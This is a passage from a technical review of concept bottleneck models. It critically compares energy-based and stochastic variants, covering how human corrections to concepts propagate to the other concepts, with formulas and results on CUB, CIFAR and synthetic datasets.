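The ECBM predicted all 112 CUB concepts correctly for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for the CEM. Their accuracy per concept was similar, at 97.3% and 96.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the ECBM captures the interaction among concepts and uses one correct prediction to improve others.

Their own ablation results make this doubtful. When they cut the weight of the global energy at prediction from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ECBM still got every concept right for 67.9% of CUB images. With the interaction almost switched off, it kept 28 of its 32 points of advantage over the CEM. The remaining 3.4 points are not clearly due to the interaction either, because raising the global weight to 0.1 or 1 also lowered the score, to 68.0%, and every other change to the three weights gave a score within a tenth of a point of that. The global energy may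 still have helped during training by shaping the concept vectors, but little of the advantage comes from concepts influencing each other at prediction.

Getting every concept right is also easy on CUB, because a model that identifies the species correctly can look up the 112 concept values that all images of that species share. The ECBM could have got every concept right this way on at least 81.2% of images, more than it achieved. On CelebA, where concept values vary from face to face, it led the CEM by 2.1 points.

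Xu and colleagues also use the ECBM's energies to compute the relations it has learned, such as the probability of one concept given another, with or without a known class. For the Kentucky warbler, yellow breast and yellow belly ranked among the top concepts, and the estimates were on average within 0.01 of the true frequencies. A user could check these figures for odd associations before relying on the model. But the figures describe the whole dataset, so they cannot show how much a correction would change the predictions for other concepts in a particular photograph.

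### Better concepts but worse classes under correction

Xu and colleagues then supplied the true values for a growing share of the concepts. On all three datasets, the ECBM had the best concept accuracy at every stage, both per concept and for the full set. But its class accuracy was lower than the CBM's and the CEM's.

As with the chain, the ECBM's lead on concepts is weak evidence for propagation, because it was already far ahead on CUB before any corrections. A cleaner test would compare the ECBM with a copy in which corrections do not change the other concepts.

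The class results are more puzzling. If a correction also improves the other concepts, the class prediction should benefit from both the correction and those improvements. Xu and colleagues explain that the CBM and the CEM have strict bottlenecks, so even a few correct concepts can greatly improve their class accuracy. This explanation fits the CBM, whose label predictor receives only the concepts, better than the CEM, whose vectors carry plenty of information beyond the concept values.

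In an appendix, Xu and colleagues corrected CUB concepts individually instead of in groups, which leaves more for the model to propagate. The ECBM again had the best concept accuracy but trailed the CEM on class accuracy. As another reason for the CEM's advantage, they cite RandInt, the random simulated corrections in the CEM's training, which the ECBM did not have. That is plausible, and training an ECBM with RandInt would have tested it. But it cannot explain why the ECBM also trailed the plain CBM in the main experiments. They add that class accuracy is not the ECBM's main purpose, which is fair but does not explain the gap.

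The direct connection from image to class probably explains more. On CUB, a version of the ECBM with only the class energy reached 82.5% class accuracy, slightly more than the full model. A version that had to predict the class through the concepts reached 72.6%, below the ordinary CBM. Before any correction, the ECBM's good class accuracy therefore depends little on its concepts. With the weights used for prediction, a corrected concept can affect the class only through an energy that is weighted a hundredth as much as the direct evidence from the image.

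### An independent test with synthetic robots

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested the ECBM with the original energy network, search and correction procedure, but with a smaller image network. In its settings, the class, concept and global energies have weights of 1, 1 and 0.01 before a person makes a correction, and 0, 0 and 3 afterwards. The model therefore predicts the class from the image until the first correction and from the concepts after it. This departs from Proposition 3.1, in which the energies that depend on the image stay in the sum.

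The researchers' main task was to sort drawings of robots into two types from body parts such as head shape and antennae. They generated the robots, so they knew the true rule and the true value of every concept. The table gives class accuracy in percent after they replaced predicted concept values with the true ones, for up to the stated number of concepts per robot. They corrected only robots for which a new value had a reasonable chance of changing the predicted type.

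| Model | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All 7 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |

The ECBM started as the best of the three but became the worst after one correct answer. The drop of 2.3 points is not large relative to standard errors of more than a point. It was clearer under a second labelling rule, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.4%, then rose to 93.7% with every concept corrected.

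A further experiment separated the effect of the new information from the effect of switching away from the image. The researchers "corrected" each model with its own predictions, so that no concept value changed. On the robots selected for correction, the ECBM's accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the CBM's did not change. With the true values, the ECBM's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on average. The true values therefore made up for nearly 10 of the points the ECBM lost by switching away from the image.

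The switch is only part of the explanation. The CEM lost even more from its own predictions, 16.4 points, because a correction replaces its blended vectors, but true values still left it 18.0 points above its starting accuracy. Not all the models had the same robots selected for correction, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the CEM makes much better use of a true value. This supports the RandInt explanation, since the CEM's training includes corrected concepts.

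The same switch would account for the results on CUB. The first correction would replace a way of predicting the class that is right for about 82% of images with one that is right for about 73%, and further corrections would first have to make up the difference. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for the comparison with the CBM, which RandInt does not.

The robot experiment reveals little about propagation because the dataset contains every combination of body parts. Knowing one part gives a model almost no information about another, so correcting one does little to help predict the rest. The experiment does show how the ECBM turns concepts into a class, and the ECBM might perform better under correction on a dataset with strongly related concepts.

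The first correction does not always reduce performance. On a second task, the models checked Sudoku boards and referred a board to a person when they could not meet a 99% accuracy target. Without help, the ECBM decided 53% of the boards. After a person verified one concept on each referred board, such as whether a given row was valid, it decided 68%. The CBM still decided more, rising from 80% to 82%, and the ECBM's results varied widely between training runs.

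Xu and colleagues trained the ECBM with different numbers of concept groups and found that class accuracy rose gradually as they added more, which they took as a sign of little leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage on the robots and found it was close to zero for the ECBM because, as they point out, the model predicts the class directly from the image. If the class prediction does not depend on the predicted concepts, no information can leak through them, but they do not explain the prediction either.

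Learning concepts can make the direct prediction worse. When the concept set covered only some of the foot shapes in the test images, removing the concept losses from training raised the ECBM's accuracy before correction by 8 points. The model uses the same image features for concepts and class, and learning the incomplete concepts appears to have left less information about the class in those features.

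### Later uses of energy

Later work has not yet settled how much the ECBM's corrections spread. Marcou and colleagues list it among the models in which a correction can affect related concepts, and its design does allow this, however large or small the effect is in practice. *EQ-CBM* (2024) also uses energy-based models, but to represent uncertainty in how the model encodes concepts. The paper reports higher concept and label accuracy than earlier models on benchmark datasets.

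## Modelling the covariance of concepts: stochastic bottlenecks

The ECBM learns which concepts go together across a whole dataset, and its search returns one combination of values without probabilities. The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues can instead describe how the concepts depend on each other in a particular image. It places one multivariate normal distribution over the logits of all the concepts, and a standard formula then gives the effect of a correction on the other concepts. This requires no fixed order, importance weights or search over combinations. But the formula needs a logit for the corrected concept, and a person supplies only a yes or a no.

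### A distribution over logits

The concept predictor of a standard CBM computes one logit per concept. In an SCBM it computes a distribution over the whole list of logits $\ell = (\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K)$:

$$\ell \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big).$$

The mean $\mu_j$ is the model's central estimate for concept $j$. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are the variances of the logits, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between pairs of logits. A covariance is positive if the two logits tend to be high or low together. Given the logits, each concept $j$ is present with probability $\sigma(\ell_j)$, independently of the others, so all dependence between concepts comes from the covariances.

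A table of numbers is a valid covariance matrix only if no weighted sum of the logits gets a negative variance, and a network that predicted the entries one by one could easily break this rule. The SCBM's network predicts a lower triangular matrix $L$ instead, called the Cholesky factor, and sets $\Sigma = LL^\top$, which always satisfies the rule. The factor also makes sampling easy, because $\mu + L\varepsilon$ has the right distribution when $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. For two logits with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, this gives

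$$\ell_1 = \mu_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \ell_2 = \mu_2 + 0.8\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2.$$

The shared $\varepsilon_1$ makes the two logits move together. One matrix multiplication produces all 112 CUB logits, so an SCBM was as fast as a hard CBM on the test set, while the autoregressive model took 15 times as long.

### Training with sampled concepts

During training the model draws $M$ lists of logits for each image. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that these draws give to the full set of true values:

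$$-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(c_j \mid \ell_j^{(m)}\big).$$

The model learns dependence between concepts because the loss multiplies their probabilities within each draw before averaging over draws. Suppose two concepts are both present, and the model makes two draws. In one draw both concepts have a probability of 0.9, and in the other both have 0.1. The average of the products is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. If the second concept's probabilities were swapped between the draws, the average would be only 0.09, although each concept would still have an average probability of 0.5. The loss is therefore lower when the logits of concepts that occur together also rise together.

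The label predictor receives zeros and ones sampled from these probabilities, so an SCBM is a hard CBM. Because the samples are discrete, gradients cannot pass through the sampling step directly. SCBMs therefore use a straight-through estimator: the model predicts the label from the sampled values but computes the gradient as if they were smooth functions of the logits. This allows both stages to be trained jointly, so the label predictor learns to compensate for the concept predictor's mistakes. The autoregressive model's label predictor does not learn to do this because it is trained independently.

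The loss also has a term for the label and a penalty on the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Marcou and colleagues write the penalty as the average absolute value of the off-diagonal entries, $|(\Sigma^{-1})_{ij}|$. An off-diagonal entry is zero when its two logits are independent given all the others. Suppose the logits for belly and breast have a correlation of 0.8, as do those for breast and throat, and belly and throat are related only through breast. The logits for belly and throat then have a correlation of 0.64, but their entry in the precision matrix is zero. The penalty therefore favours having few direct links between concepts but still allows indirect correlations. In the experiments of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the penalty's weight made little difference.

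### One covariance matrix or one per image

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested two versions of the SCBM. The global version learns a single matrix $\Sigma$ for all images. The per-image version, which they call amortized, predicts a matrix $\Sigma(x)$ from each image.

The per-image version suits propagation better. In the first section's example, evening light makes both the breast and the belly uncertain, so their logits should have a large covariance. A sharp photograph has no such shared uncertainty, so the covariance should be close to zero. A global matrix has to use the same value for both photographs. The sigmoid reduces this problem because a given shift in a logit changes a confident prediction less than an uncertain one. Adding 2 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but adding 2 to −5 raises it only from 0.01 to 0.05.

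The global matrix also starts training from the covariance measured across the dataset, which includes associations that the image alone already reveals. Training can shrink these entries, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues set the weight of the penalty that would encourage this to zero for the global version. However, the global version lets users inspect the learned relations in a single table. Users could also edit an entry they think is wrong, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention but leave to future work.

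### How a correction changes the remaining concepts

Let $S$ be the corrected concepts, $R$ the remaining ones, and $\ell'_S$ the logits that the model assigns to the corrections. The remaining logits still follow a normal distribution, with mean and covariance

$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\ell'_S - \mu_S), \qquad \bar\Sigma_{RR} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{SR}.$$

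The difference $\ell'_S - \mu_S$ measures how far the corrected logits are from the model's predictions. If it is zero, the other means do not change. The block $\Sigma_{RS}$ contains the covariances between the remaining and corrected concepts, and propagates the shift from the corrected concepts to the remaining ones.

The factor $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ scales the shift correctly and prevents double counting. Suppose all variances are 1, two corrected logits have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with a third logit. If one corrected logit rises by 2, the third rises by 1.6. If both rise by 2, the third rises by about 1.7 rather than 3.2, because the second correction adds little information to the first.

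The subtracted term in the covariance formula is the uncertainty that the corrections remove. It depends on which concepts a person corrects, but not on the answers given. For the two logits with covariance 0.8, correcting the first reduces the variance of the second from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

The model then draws the remaining logits from the updated distribution and turns them into zeros and ones. The label predictor receives the person's exact values for the corrected concepts, so the logit $\ell'_S$ is used only to update the other concepts.

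### Turning a yes into a logit

A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which would make every correlated concept certain if used in the formula. The model must therefore use a finite logit, whose value determines how strongly the correction propagates.

An SCBM could set a corrected concept's logit by the rule of Koh and colleagues, which uses the 95th training percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent", and which they called "ad-hoc". In their models a poor choice affected one input of the label predictor, but in an SCBM it affects every correlated concept and can push them the wrong way. Suppose the model predicts a logit of 4 for "yellow breast", and the 95th percentile is 3. When a person confirms the yellow breast, its logit falls by 1, and the formula lowers the logit for "yellow belly" too. The error can be worse with rare concepts. If a concept is present in 2%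 of images, even the 95th percentile of its logits may be negative, so confirming it would set its logit to a value that means "probably absent".

Vandenhirtz and colleagues replace the percentiles with a rule based on the model's own uncertainty. It chooses the logits that make the person's answers most probable, subject to two conditions. Each logit must move towards the answer, upwards for "present" and downwards for "absent". The logits must also stay within a confidence region around the prediction:

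$$-2\big(\log p(\ell'_S \mid \mu_S, \Sigma_{SS}) - \log p(\mu_S \mid \mu_S, \Sigma_{SS})\big) \le \chi^2_{d,\,1-\alpha}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of corrected concepts. The threshold on the right comes from the chi-squared distribution, which the left-hand side follows when $\ell'_S$ is a random draw from the model. Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the 99% region. For a single correction the threshold is 6.63, and its square root is 2.576, so the logit moves 2.576 standard deviations in the direction of the answer.

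Suppose two concepts have mean logits of −0.5 and −0.3, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and a person confirms the first. Its logit rises to −0.5 + 2.576 = 2.08. The second mean becomes

$$-0.3 + 0.8 \times 2.576 = 1.76,$$

and the probability at the mean rises from 0.43 to 0.85. If the person had ruled out the first concept, the second mean would have fallen to −2.36, a probability of 0.09. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the first logit, with invented percentiles.

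| Choice of the first logit after "present" | First logit | Second mean | Second probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.43 |
| 95th percentile, rare concept | −1.50 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| 95th percentile, common concept | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 99% confidence region | 2.08 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| Fixed probability of 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.46 | 0.92 |
| Fixed probability of 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.63 | 1.00 |

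The same answer from the same person can thus lower the second concept's probability to 0.25 or raise it to nearly 1. The confidence level has a smaller effect. A 90% region allows a shift of 1.645, which would raise the probability to 0.73.

When a human corrects several concepts, an optimisation program searches for the best point in the region. Moving a logit from −2 to −1 makes "present" much more probable, while moving it from 4 to 5 hardly changes the probability. The program therefore uses most of the permitted distance on concepts that the model predicted badly.

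### Is the update too strong?

The confidence region guarantees that the change is in the right direction, but not that it is the right size. In an SCBM, a concept is a random draw with probability $\sigma(\ell_j)$, so learning that it is present is only moderate evidence that its logit was high. Bayes' rule would weight each possible logit by how probable it makes the human's answer. For the two concepts above, averaging over all possible logits, Bayes' rule raises the second concept's probability from 0.44 to about 0.52, while the confidence region raises it to 0.84.

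*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that standard CBMs violate Bayes' rule when they convert a correction into a logit with the inverse sigmoid, because this ignores each logit's prior probability. The confidence region accounts for this probability, but only as a boundary, and a single correction always goes straight to that boundary.

As a result, a single correction has the same effect whether it contradicts or confirms the model's prediction. Suppose the first mean in the example were 5 instead of −0.5, so that the model already gave the concept a 99% probability. A person who confirmed the concept would provide almost no information, but the rule would still add 2.576 to the first logit and 2.06 to the second, raising the second probability from 0.43 to 0.85. A per-image matrix can avoid this by giving confident predictions small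 variances, but a global matrix cannot.

A strong rule does compensate for a weakness in the model, which needs very large variances to express close ties between concepts. For the yellow bird in the first section, the breast and belly had the same colour with probability 0.90. Even two perfectly correlated logits would need a standard deviation of about 7.5 to produce that joint distribution. The confidence region would then shift the logits by about 19, and confirming the breast would raise the belly's probability from 0.40 to almost 1, when the correct value is 0.875. On CUB, where the species determines every concept, this overconfidence may do little harm and could even help. It is riskier where concepts vary within a class.

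### Accuracy and calibration before correction

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the SCBM on three datasets, training every model with ten random seeds. They built the first dataset by drawing concept logits from a normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and generating the inputs and labels from these logits. This matches the SCBM's assumptions. The second was CUB with its usual 112 concepts. For the third, CIFAR-10, they used 143 concepts that GPT-3 had produced for earlier work. They used CLIP to label each concept as present or absent by comparing how well the image matched the concept and its negation.

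The table gives accuracy in percent before any correction. "Concepts" is the average accuracy per concept.

| Model | Synthetic, concepts | Synthetic, label | CUB, concepts | CUB, label | CIFAR-10, concepts | CIFAR-10, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 61.4 | 58.4 | 95.0 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 69.7 |
| CEM | 61.4 | 58.0 | 95.1 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 72.2 |
| Autoregressive | 62.2 | 59.6 | 95.3 | 69.2 | 85.3 | 68.9 |
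| SCBM, global | 61.6 | 58.4 | 95.0 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 70.7 |
| SCBM, per image | 62.4 | 59.0 | 95.2 | 69.9 | 86.0 | 71.7 |

No model is the most accurate in every column. The per-image SCBM beats the hard CBM in all of them, by about 2 points on CUB and CIFAR-10 labels, but its lead over the CEM on CUB labels is smaller than the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-10, the CEM predicts labels most accurately and concepts least accurately, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of leakage. The results support their conclusion that modelling the covariance does not reduce accuracy.

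The SCBM's probabilities were also better calibrated, as measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often it was present. On CIFAR-10 this error was 2.2% for the per-image SCBM, 4.9% for the hard CBM, 6.1% for the autoregressive model and 7.1% for the CEM. On CUB the per-image SCBM also had the lowest error, at 1.9% against 2.4% for the hard CBM. On the synthetic data the autoregressive model had the lowest error at 13.5%, followed by the per-image SCBM at 15.6%, while the hard CBM had 22.4%.

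Good calibration helps an uncertainty-based selection policy, but the variances alone could explain much of the gain. Averaging over an uncertain logit moves a probability towards 0.5, so a mean logit of 3 gives 0.95 with no variance but about 0.80 with a standard deviation of 3. An SCBM with covariances fixed at zero would show how much the dependence contributes, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The figures also describe single concepts before correction, so they don't show whether concepts given a probability of 0.85 after a correction are present 85% of the time, and the calculation above gives reason to doubt it.

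### The intervention curves

When concepts were corrected in order of uncertainty, concept accuracy rose much faster in the SCBMs than in the other models on all three datasets. Label accuracy also rose faster, and the advantage was clearest after a few corrections, the case that matters most in practice. The per-image version did better on the two image datasets, and the global version did slightly better on the synthetic data, where the true covariance is the same for every example. The SCBMs also clearly led on CIFAR-100, which has 892 concepts and on which corrections sometimes made the autoregressive model worse.

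The autoregressive model's concept accuracy remained lower than the SCBMs', and its label accuracy caught up only when a person had corrected nearly every concept. At that point, few concepts are left for corrections to propagate to, and the model's label predictor benefits from having been trained on true concept values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that an SCBM could also be trained independently, and that few people would correct so many concepts for one image.

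The CEM responded poorly to corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that its vectors leak information and adapt badly to a corrected value. But they trained it without RandInt, the simulated corrections normally used in training a CEM, so that no model in the comparison was trained with corrections. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the architecture, but it gives little evidence of how an SCBM compares with a normally trained CEM.

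Corrections in random order also improved the SCBMs' predictions, though much more slowly on CUB than corrections in order of uncertainty. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) later measured both orders on CUB with three seeds per model. It scaled the area under the intervention curve to lie between 0 and 1, which makes it roughly the average accuracy along the curve. In random order, the area for label accuracy was 0.893 for a standard CBM with hard concepts and up to 0.923 for the per-image SCBM. In order of uncertainty, the figures were 0.955 and 0.966. Propagation helped in both cases, but it added less than half as much when corrections were made in order of uncertainty.

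### A second look at the confidence region

Vandenhirtz and colleagues credit part of the improvement in label accuracy to the confidence region. Hoffmann and colleagues, who include the same three SCBM designers, compared the region with three simpler rules. The first sets the probability of a corrected concept very close to 0 or 1, the second sets it to 0.05 or 0.95, and the third uses the percentiles of Koh and colleagues. The table shows the area under the label accuracy curve on CUB.

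| Rule for the corrected logit | Global, by uncertainty | Global, random order | Per image, by uncertainty | Per image, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to 0 or 1 | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.965 | 0.923 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.839 | 0.965 | 0.910 |
| 5th or 95th percentile | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.923 |
| Confidence region | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.966 | 0.920 |

The confidence region was the best rule in only one of the four settings, by a margin of 0.001. It did somewhat better on concept accuracy, where it was the best rule for both versions of the SCBM when the order was random. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that no rule is best overall and advise users to compare several on their own data.

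The crudest rule, which sets the corrected concept's probability very close to 0 or 1, won or nearly won three of the four label comparisons. One possible reason is that it makes a larger shift when the correction is more surprising. With a target logit of 6.9, for example, it shifts a concept with a mean logit of −5 by 11.9 but one with a mean logit of 5 by only 1.9, whereas the confidence region treats both alike.

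With a bad choice of rule, such as the one with 0.05 and 0.95, propagation can hurt performance. In random order with a global matrix, that rule's area was 0.839, well below the 0.893 of the standard CBM, which doesn't propagate corrections. A person's correct answers even made the concepts less accurate on average, since the area for concept accuracy was 0.915 and the model had started with 94.5% of its concepts right.

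The likely cause is the wrong-way push described above. The model predicts about 19 out of 20 CUB concepts correctly before any correction, so when concepts are corrected in random order, most corrections confirm a prediction. If the model was already more than 95% sure of a concept, confirming it pulls its logit back towards zero, which shifts the related concepts too. In a standard CBM, where nothing propagates, the same rule reduced the label area by less than a hundredth and left concept accuracy unchanged.

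The per-image SCBM depended much less on the rule. With concepts chosen by uncertainty, its four label results lie within 0.002 of each other. Marcou and colleagues returned to the percentile rule in 2026. On AwA2, with concepts corrected in random order, their SCBM's ability to tell present from absent concepts fell slightly at first, then recovered as they corrected more. They do not explain the dip, but a push in the wrong direction would produce one, since the model's concept predictions were almost perfect before any corrections.

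### Results in other comparisons

In later comparisons, the SCBM's label accuracy before correction ranged from slightly above that of other models to far below it. Marcou and colleagues measured 71.3% for the SCBM on CUB, against 69.6% for a hard CBM and 70.5% for a CEM. On AwA2 the SCBM had the lowest accuracy of the three, though all were within a point of each other at about 92%. In Hoffmann and colleagues' CUB experiments, the per-image version was 1.2 points above the standard CBM and the global version was 1.9 points below it.

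*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* compares the SCBM with two standard CBMs, one with a linear label predictor and one with a small network, in eleven settings that range from synthetic data to chest x-rays. The SCBM had higher label accuracy than both CBMs in nine settings, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. It was clearly more accurate on CelebA (72.2% against 71.3% for the better CBM) and on the x-rays (78.4% against 76.7%), though the CEM was more accurate than the SCBM on both.

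*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports the least favourable results for the SCBM, from tests with deliberately incomplete concept sets. With 64 of the 143 CIFAR-10 concepts, label accuracy was 62.3% for the SCBM, 68.9% for the autoregressive model and 73.8% for a soft CBM. With 12 of the concept groups on CUB, the figures were 73.5%, 75.5% and 77.6%, respectively. Leakage can explain the soft CBM's advantage over the SCBM, but not the autoregressive model's, since that model uses hard concepts, as the SCBM does.

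The soft CBM's error sometimes grew as more concepts were corrected, a problem that the SCBM and the autoregressive model avoided. But both did worse on CIFAR-10 and CUB than a model designed to remove leakage, which trains the representation of each concept to hold information about that concept alone. In its milder settings, this model also had higher label accuracy than the SCBM before any correction, so part of its lead did not come from the corrections. On AwA2, all the models responded to corrections almost identically.

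### What a covariance matrix cannot express

A normal distribution captures only pairwise dependence between logits, and correcting one logit always has a linear effect on the others. If confirming a concept raises another logit by 2, ruling the concept out with an equal and opposite shift lowers that logit by 2. The dependence between real concepts is often asymmetric. An animal with hooves almost certainly has four legs, but an animal without hooves may well have four legs too. The sigmoid and a suitable mean can produce some of this asymmetry, but in an autoregressive model the network for "four legs" could learn a different response to each answer.

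Mutually exclusive concepts are a harder case. Ten wing colours, for example, should all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, but no valid covariance matrix allows this. If every pair among the ten logits has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/9. Confirming "red wing" then lowers each of the other nine logits by at most 2.576/9, or 0.29 standard deviations. Koh and colleagues' rule, which settles a whole group of colours with one answer, handles this case better than any covariance matrix can.

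The matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts. It has 6,328 distinct entries for the 112 concepts of CUB and 398,278 for the 892 of CIFAR-100, and the per-image version has to predict all of them for every image. Predicting them from 512 image features with a single linear layer would take about 3 million weights for CUB and 204 million for CIFAR-100. Vandenhirtz and colleagues named this growth as an obstacle to larger concept sets in 2024, and Marcou and colleagues still list it as a limitation in 2026. A global matrix avoids the large layer, but it applies the same dependence between concepts to every image.

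## Adding covariance to trained models and to unlabelled variables

An SCBM learns its covariance matrix along with the rest of the model. Someone who has a trained CBM would therefore have to train a new model to get propagation, and may lack the computing power or the original data. To avoid this retraining, Hoffmann and colleagues designed the post-hoc SCBM, which keeps the trained CBM unchanged and adds a small module that predicts the covariance matrix.

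### A covariance module for a trained model

The post-hoc SCBM uses the trained CBM's logits as the mean $\mu(x)$ of a normal distribution. Training changes only the covariance, which can again be global or per image. Corrections then reach the other concepts through the same formula as in an SCBM. Switching the module off restores the original CBM exactly, which is useful when someone has already tested that model and wants to keep its behaviour for cases that nobody corrects.

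Because the means stay fixed, the module has little effect on single concepts before a correction. Averaging over an uncertain logit never moves its probability across 0.5, so a concept that the CBM predicted as present remains present. The per-image version predicted 95.0% of CUB concepts correctly, compared with 94.9% for the CBM. The module does change which concepts occur together in the sampled zeros and ones, which can help the label predictor. With a global matrix, label accuracy before correction was 68.4%, compared with 67.4% for the CBM and 65.5% for an SCBM trained from scratch.

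The table gives the area under the label accuracy curve on CUB for the models with a global matrix. Each correction set the concept's probability very close to 0 or 1.

| Model | By uncertainty | Random order | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.955 | 0.893 | 7,204 |
| SCBM | 0.967 | 0.909 | 8,134 |
| Post-hoc SCBM | 0.968 | 0.908 | 740 |
| Post-hoc SCBM, simulated corrections | 0.971 | 0.885 | 14,084 |

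The post-hoc SCBM without simulated corrections matched the full SCBM after 740 seconds of training, a tenth of the full SCBM's training time. But this doesn't include the time it took to train the CBM. Training both from scratch would take about 7,900 seconds, hardly less than training an SCBM. The method saves time only for people who already have a CBM, and they still need images with concept annotations to train the module.

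The per-image version did not match the full SCBM as closely. When concepts were corrected in order of uncertainty, its area was slightly larger (0.967 against 0.965), but the SCBM improved faster over the first few corrections, which matter most in practice. In random order, the post-hoc model reached 0.913 and the SCBM 0.923, so the module achieved about two-thirds of the SCBM's gain over a standard CBM, possibly because the frozen image features come from a network whose training did not require it to represent which concepts are uncertain together.

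All of these results come from CUB, whose unusually strong dependencies between concepts may make the gain larger than it would be elsewhere.

### Training the covariance on simulated corrections

An SCBM's updates can be much too strong, and ordinary training does not fix this because it never measures the loss after a correction. Hoffmann and colleagues' second way of training the module does. For each image, the procedure is:

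1. Choose a fifth of the concepts at random, or about 22 of the 112, and set them to their true values.
2. Update the means and covariances of the other concepts.
3. Draw logits from the updated distribution, turn them into zeros and ones, and predict the label.
4. Compute the loss for the concepts and the label.
5. Repeat for 20 random choices of concepts and average the losses.

If the updates overshoot, the loss rises, and training can shrink the covariances until the updates are a suitable size. The 20 repetitions help explain why this version took 19 times as long to train as the first, and longer than a complete SCBM.

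The benefit was small and depended on the order of correction. The area rose from 0.968 to 0.971 when concepts were corrected in order of uncertainty. In random order it fell from 0.908 to 0.885, which is worse than a standard CBM without propagation. The area for concept accuracy in random order was also below the standard CBM's, at 0.955 against 0.966. Since the module hardly affects which concepts are right before a correction, the corrections probably made predictions for some of the other concepts worse.

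This is surprising, because the training procedure itself picks concepts at random. But it always supplies about 22 corrections at once, so the module never learns how far to move the other concepts after only one or two. Varying the number of simulated corrections would test this explanation.

The module was trained with a rule that sets the corrected probability very close to 0 or 1, and it also worked badly with any rule that differed much from this one. When concepts were corrected in order of uncertainty, switching to the confidence region reduced the area from 0.971 to 0.938, and switching to the percentile rule reduced it to 0.904. Both are below the standard CBM's 0.955.

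The conditioning formula suggests why. Suppose two logits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If a rule moves the first logit to a fixed target, the second moves 0.8 times as far. Multiplying every entry of the matrix by 4 gives variances of 4 and a covariance of 3.2, but the ratio is still 0.8, so the update to the mean doesn't change. If the rule instead moves the first logit to the limit of the confidence region, 2.576 standard deviations away, the second moves by 4.12 instead of 2.06, because the standard deviation has doubled. Training with fixed targets therefore provides little signal about the scale that the confidence region depends on. Anyone who trains on simulated corrections should choose the rule before training and keep to it.

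### Incomplete concept sets

Better covariances among the annotated concepts cannot make up for a concept set that omits something the label depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in this way, because annotating many concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a future task will need. Finding concepts automatically does not remove the problem, because models built on those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

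Marcou and colleagues study two deliberately incomplete datasets. CUB-Incomplete keeps 22 of the 112 bird concepts, covering the bill, head and tail patterns, breast colour and wing shape. AwA2-Incomplete keeps 9 of the 85 animal concepts: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. They also trained a linear classifier on the true values of these concepts to test how well the concepts alone identify the bird or animal. It correctly classified 84.9% of the birds and 76.2% of the animals.

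An SCBM reached only 49.0% accuracy on CUB-Incomplete and 68.4% on AwA2-Incomplete. Most of its errors on AwA2-Incomplete come from the missing concepts, because the classifier is 24 points short of perfect accuracy even when given the true values of the remaining concepts. On CUB-Incomplete, more of the errors come from mispredicting the concepts it does have, which accounts for most of the 36-point gap between 49.0% and the 84.9% reached with true values.

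### Residual variables that respond to corrections

A side channel can make up for missing concepts, but it can distort the label prediction when a correction leaves its extra variables unchanged. Suppose one extra variable separates zebras and tigers from other animals, and the model misses the stripes on a tiger in deep shade. When a person then confirms "stripes", the extra variable keeps the value computed from the dark photograph, so it still lowers the model's score for "tiger".

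The residual SCBM of Marcou and colleagues lets the correction change the extra variables too. It calls them residual variables and gives them logits $z_r$, which share one normal distribution with the concept logits $z_c$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_c \\ z_r \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{bmatrix} \mu_c(x) \\ \mu_r(x) \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma_{cc}(x) & \Sigma_{cr}(x) \\ \Sigma_{rc}(x) & \Sigma_{rr}(x) \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

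The block $\Sigma_{cc}$ holds the covariances among the concepts, as in an SCBM. The block $\Sigma_{cr}$ holds those between concepts and residuals, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ is its transpose. The model turns all the logits into zeros and ones and passes them to a linear label predictor.

After a correction, the SCBM's conditioning formula updates the residuals along with the remaining concepts. The covariances in $\Sigma_{rc}$ determine how much each residual changes.

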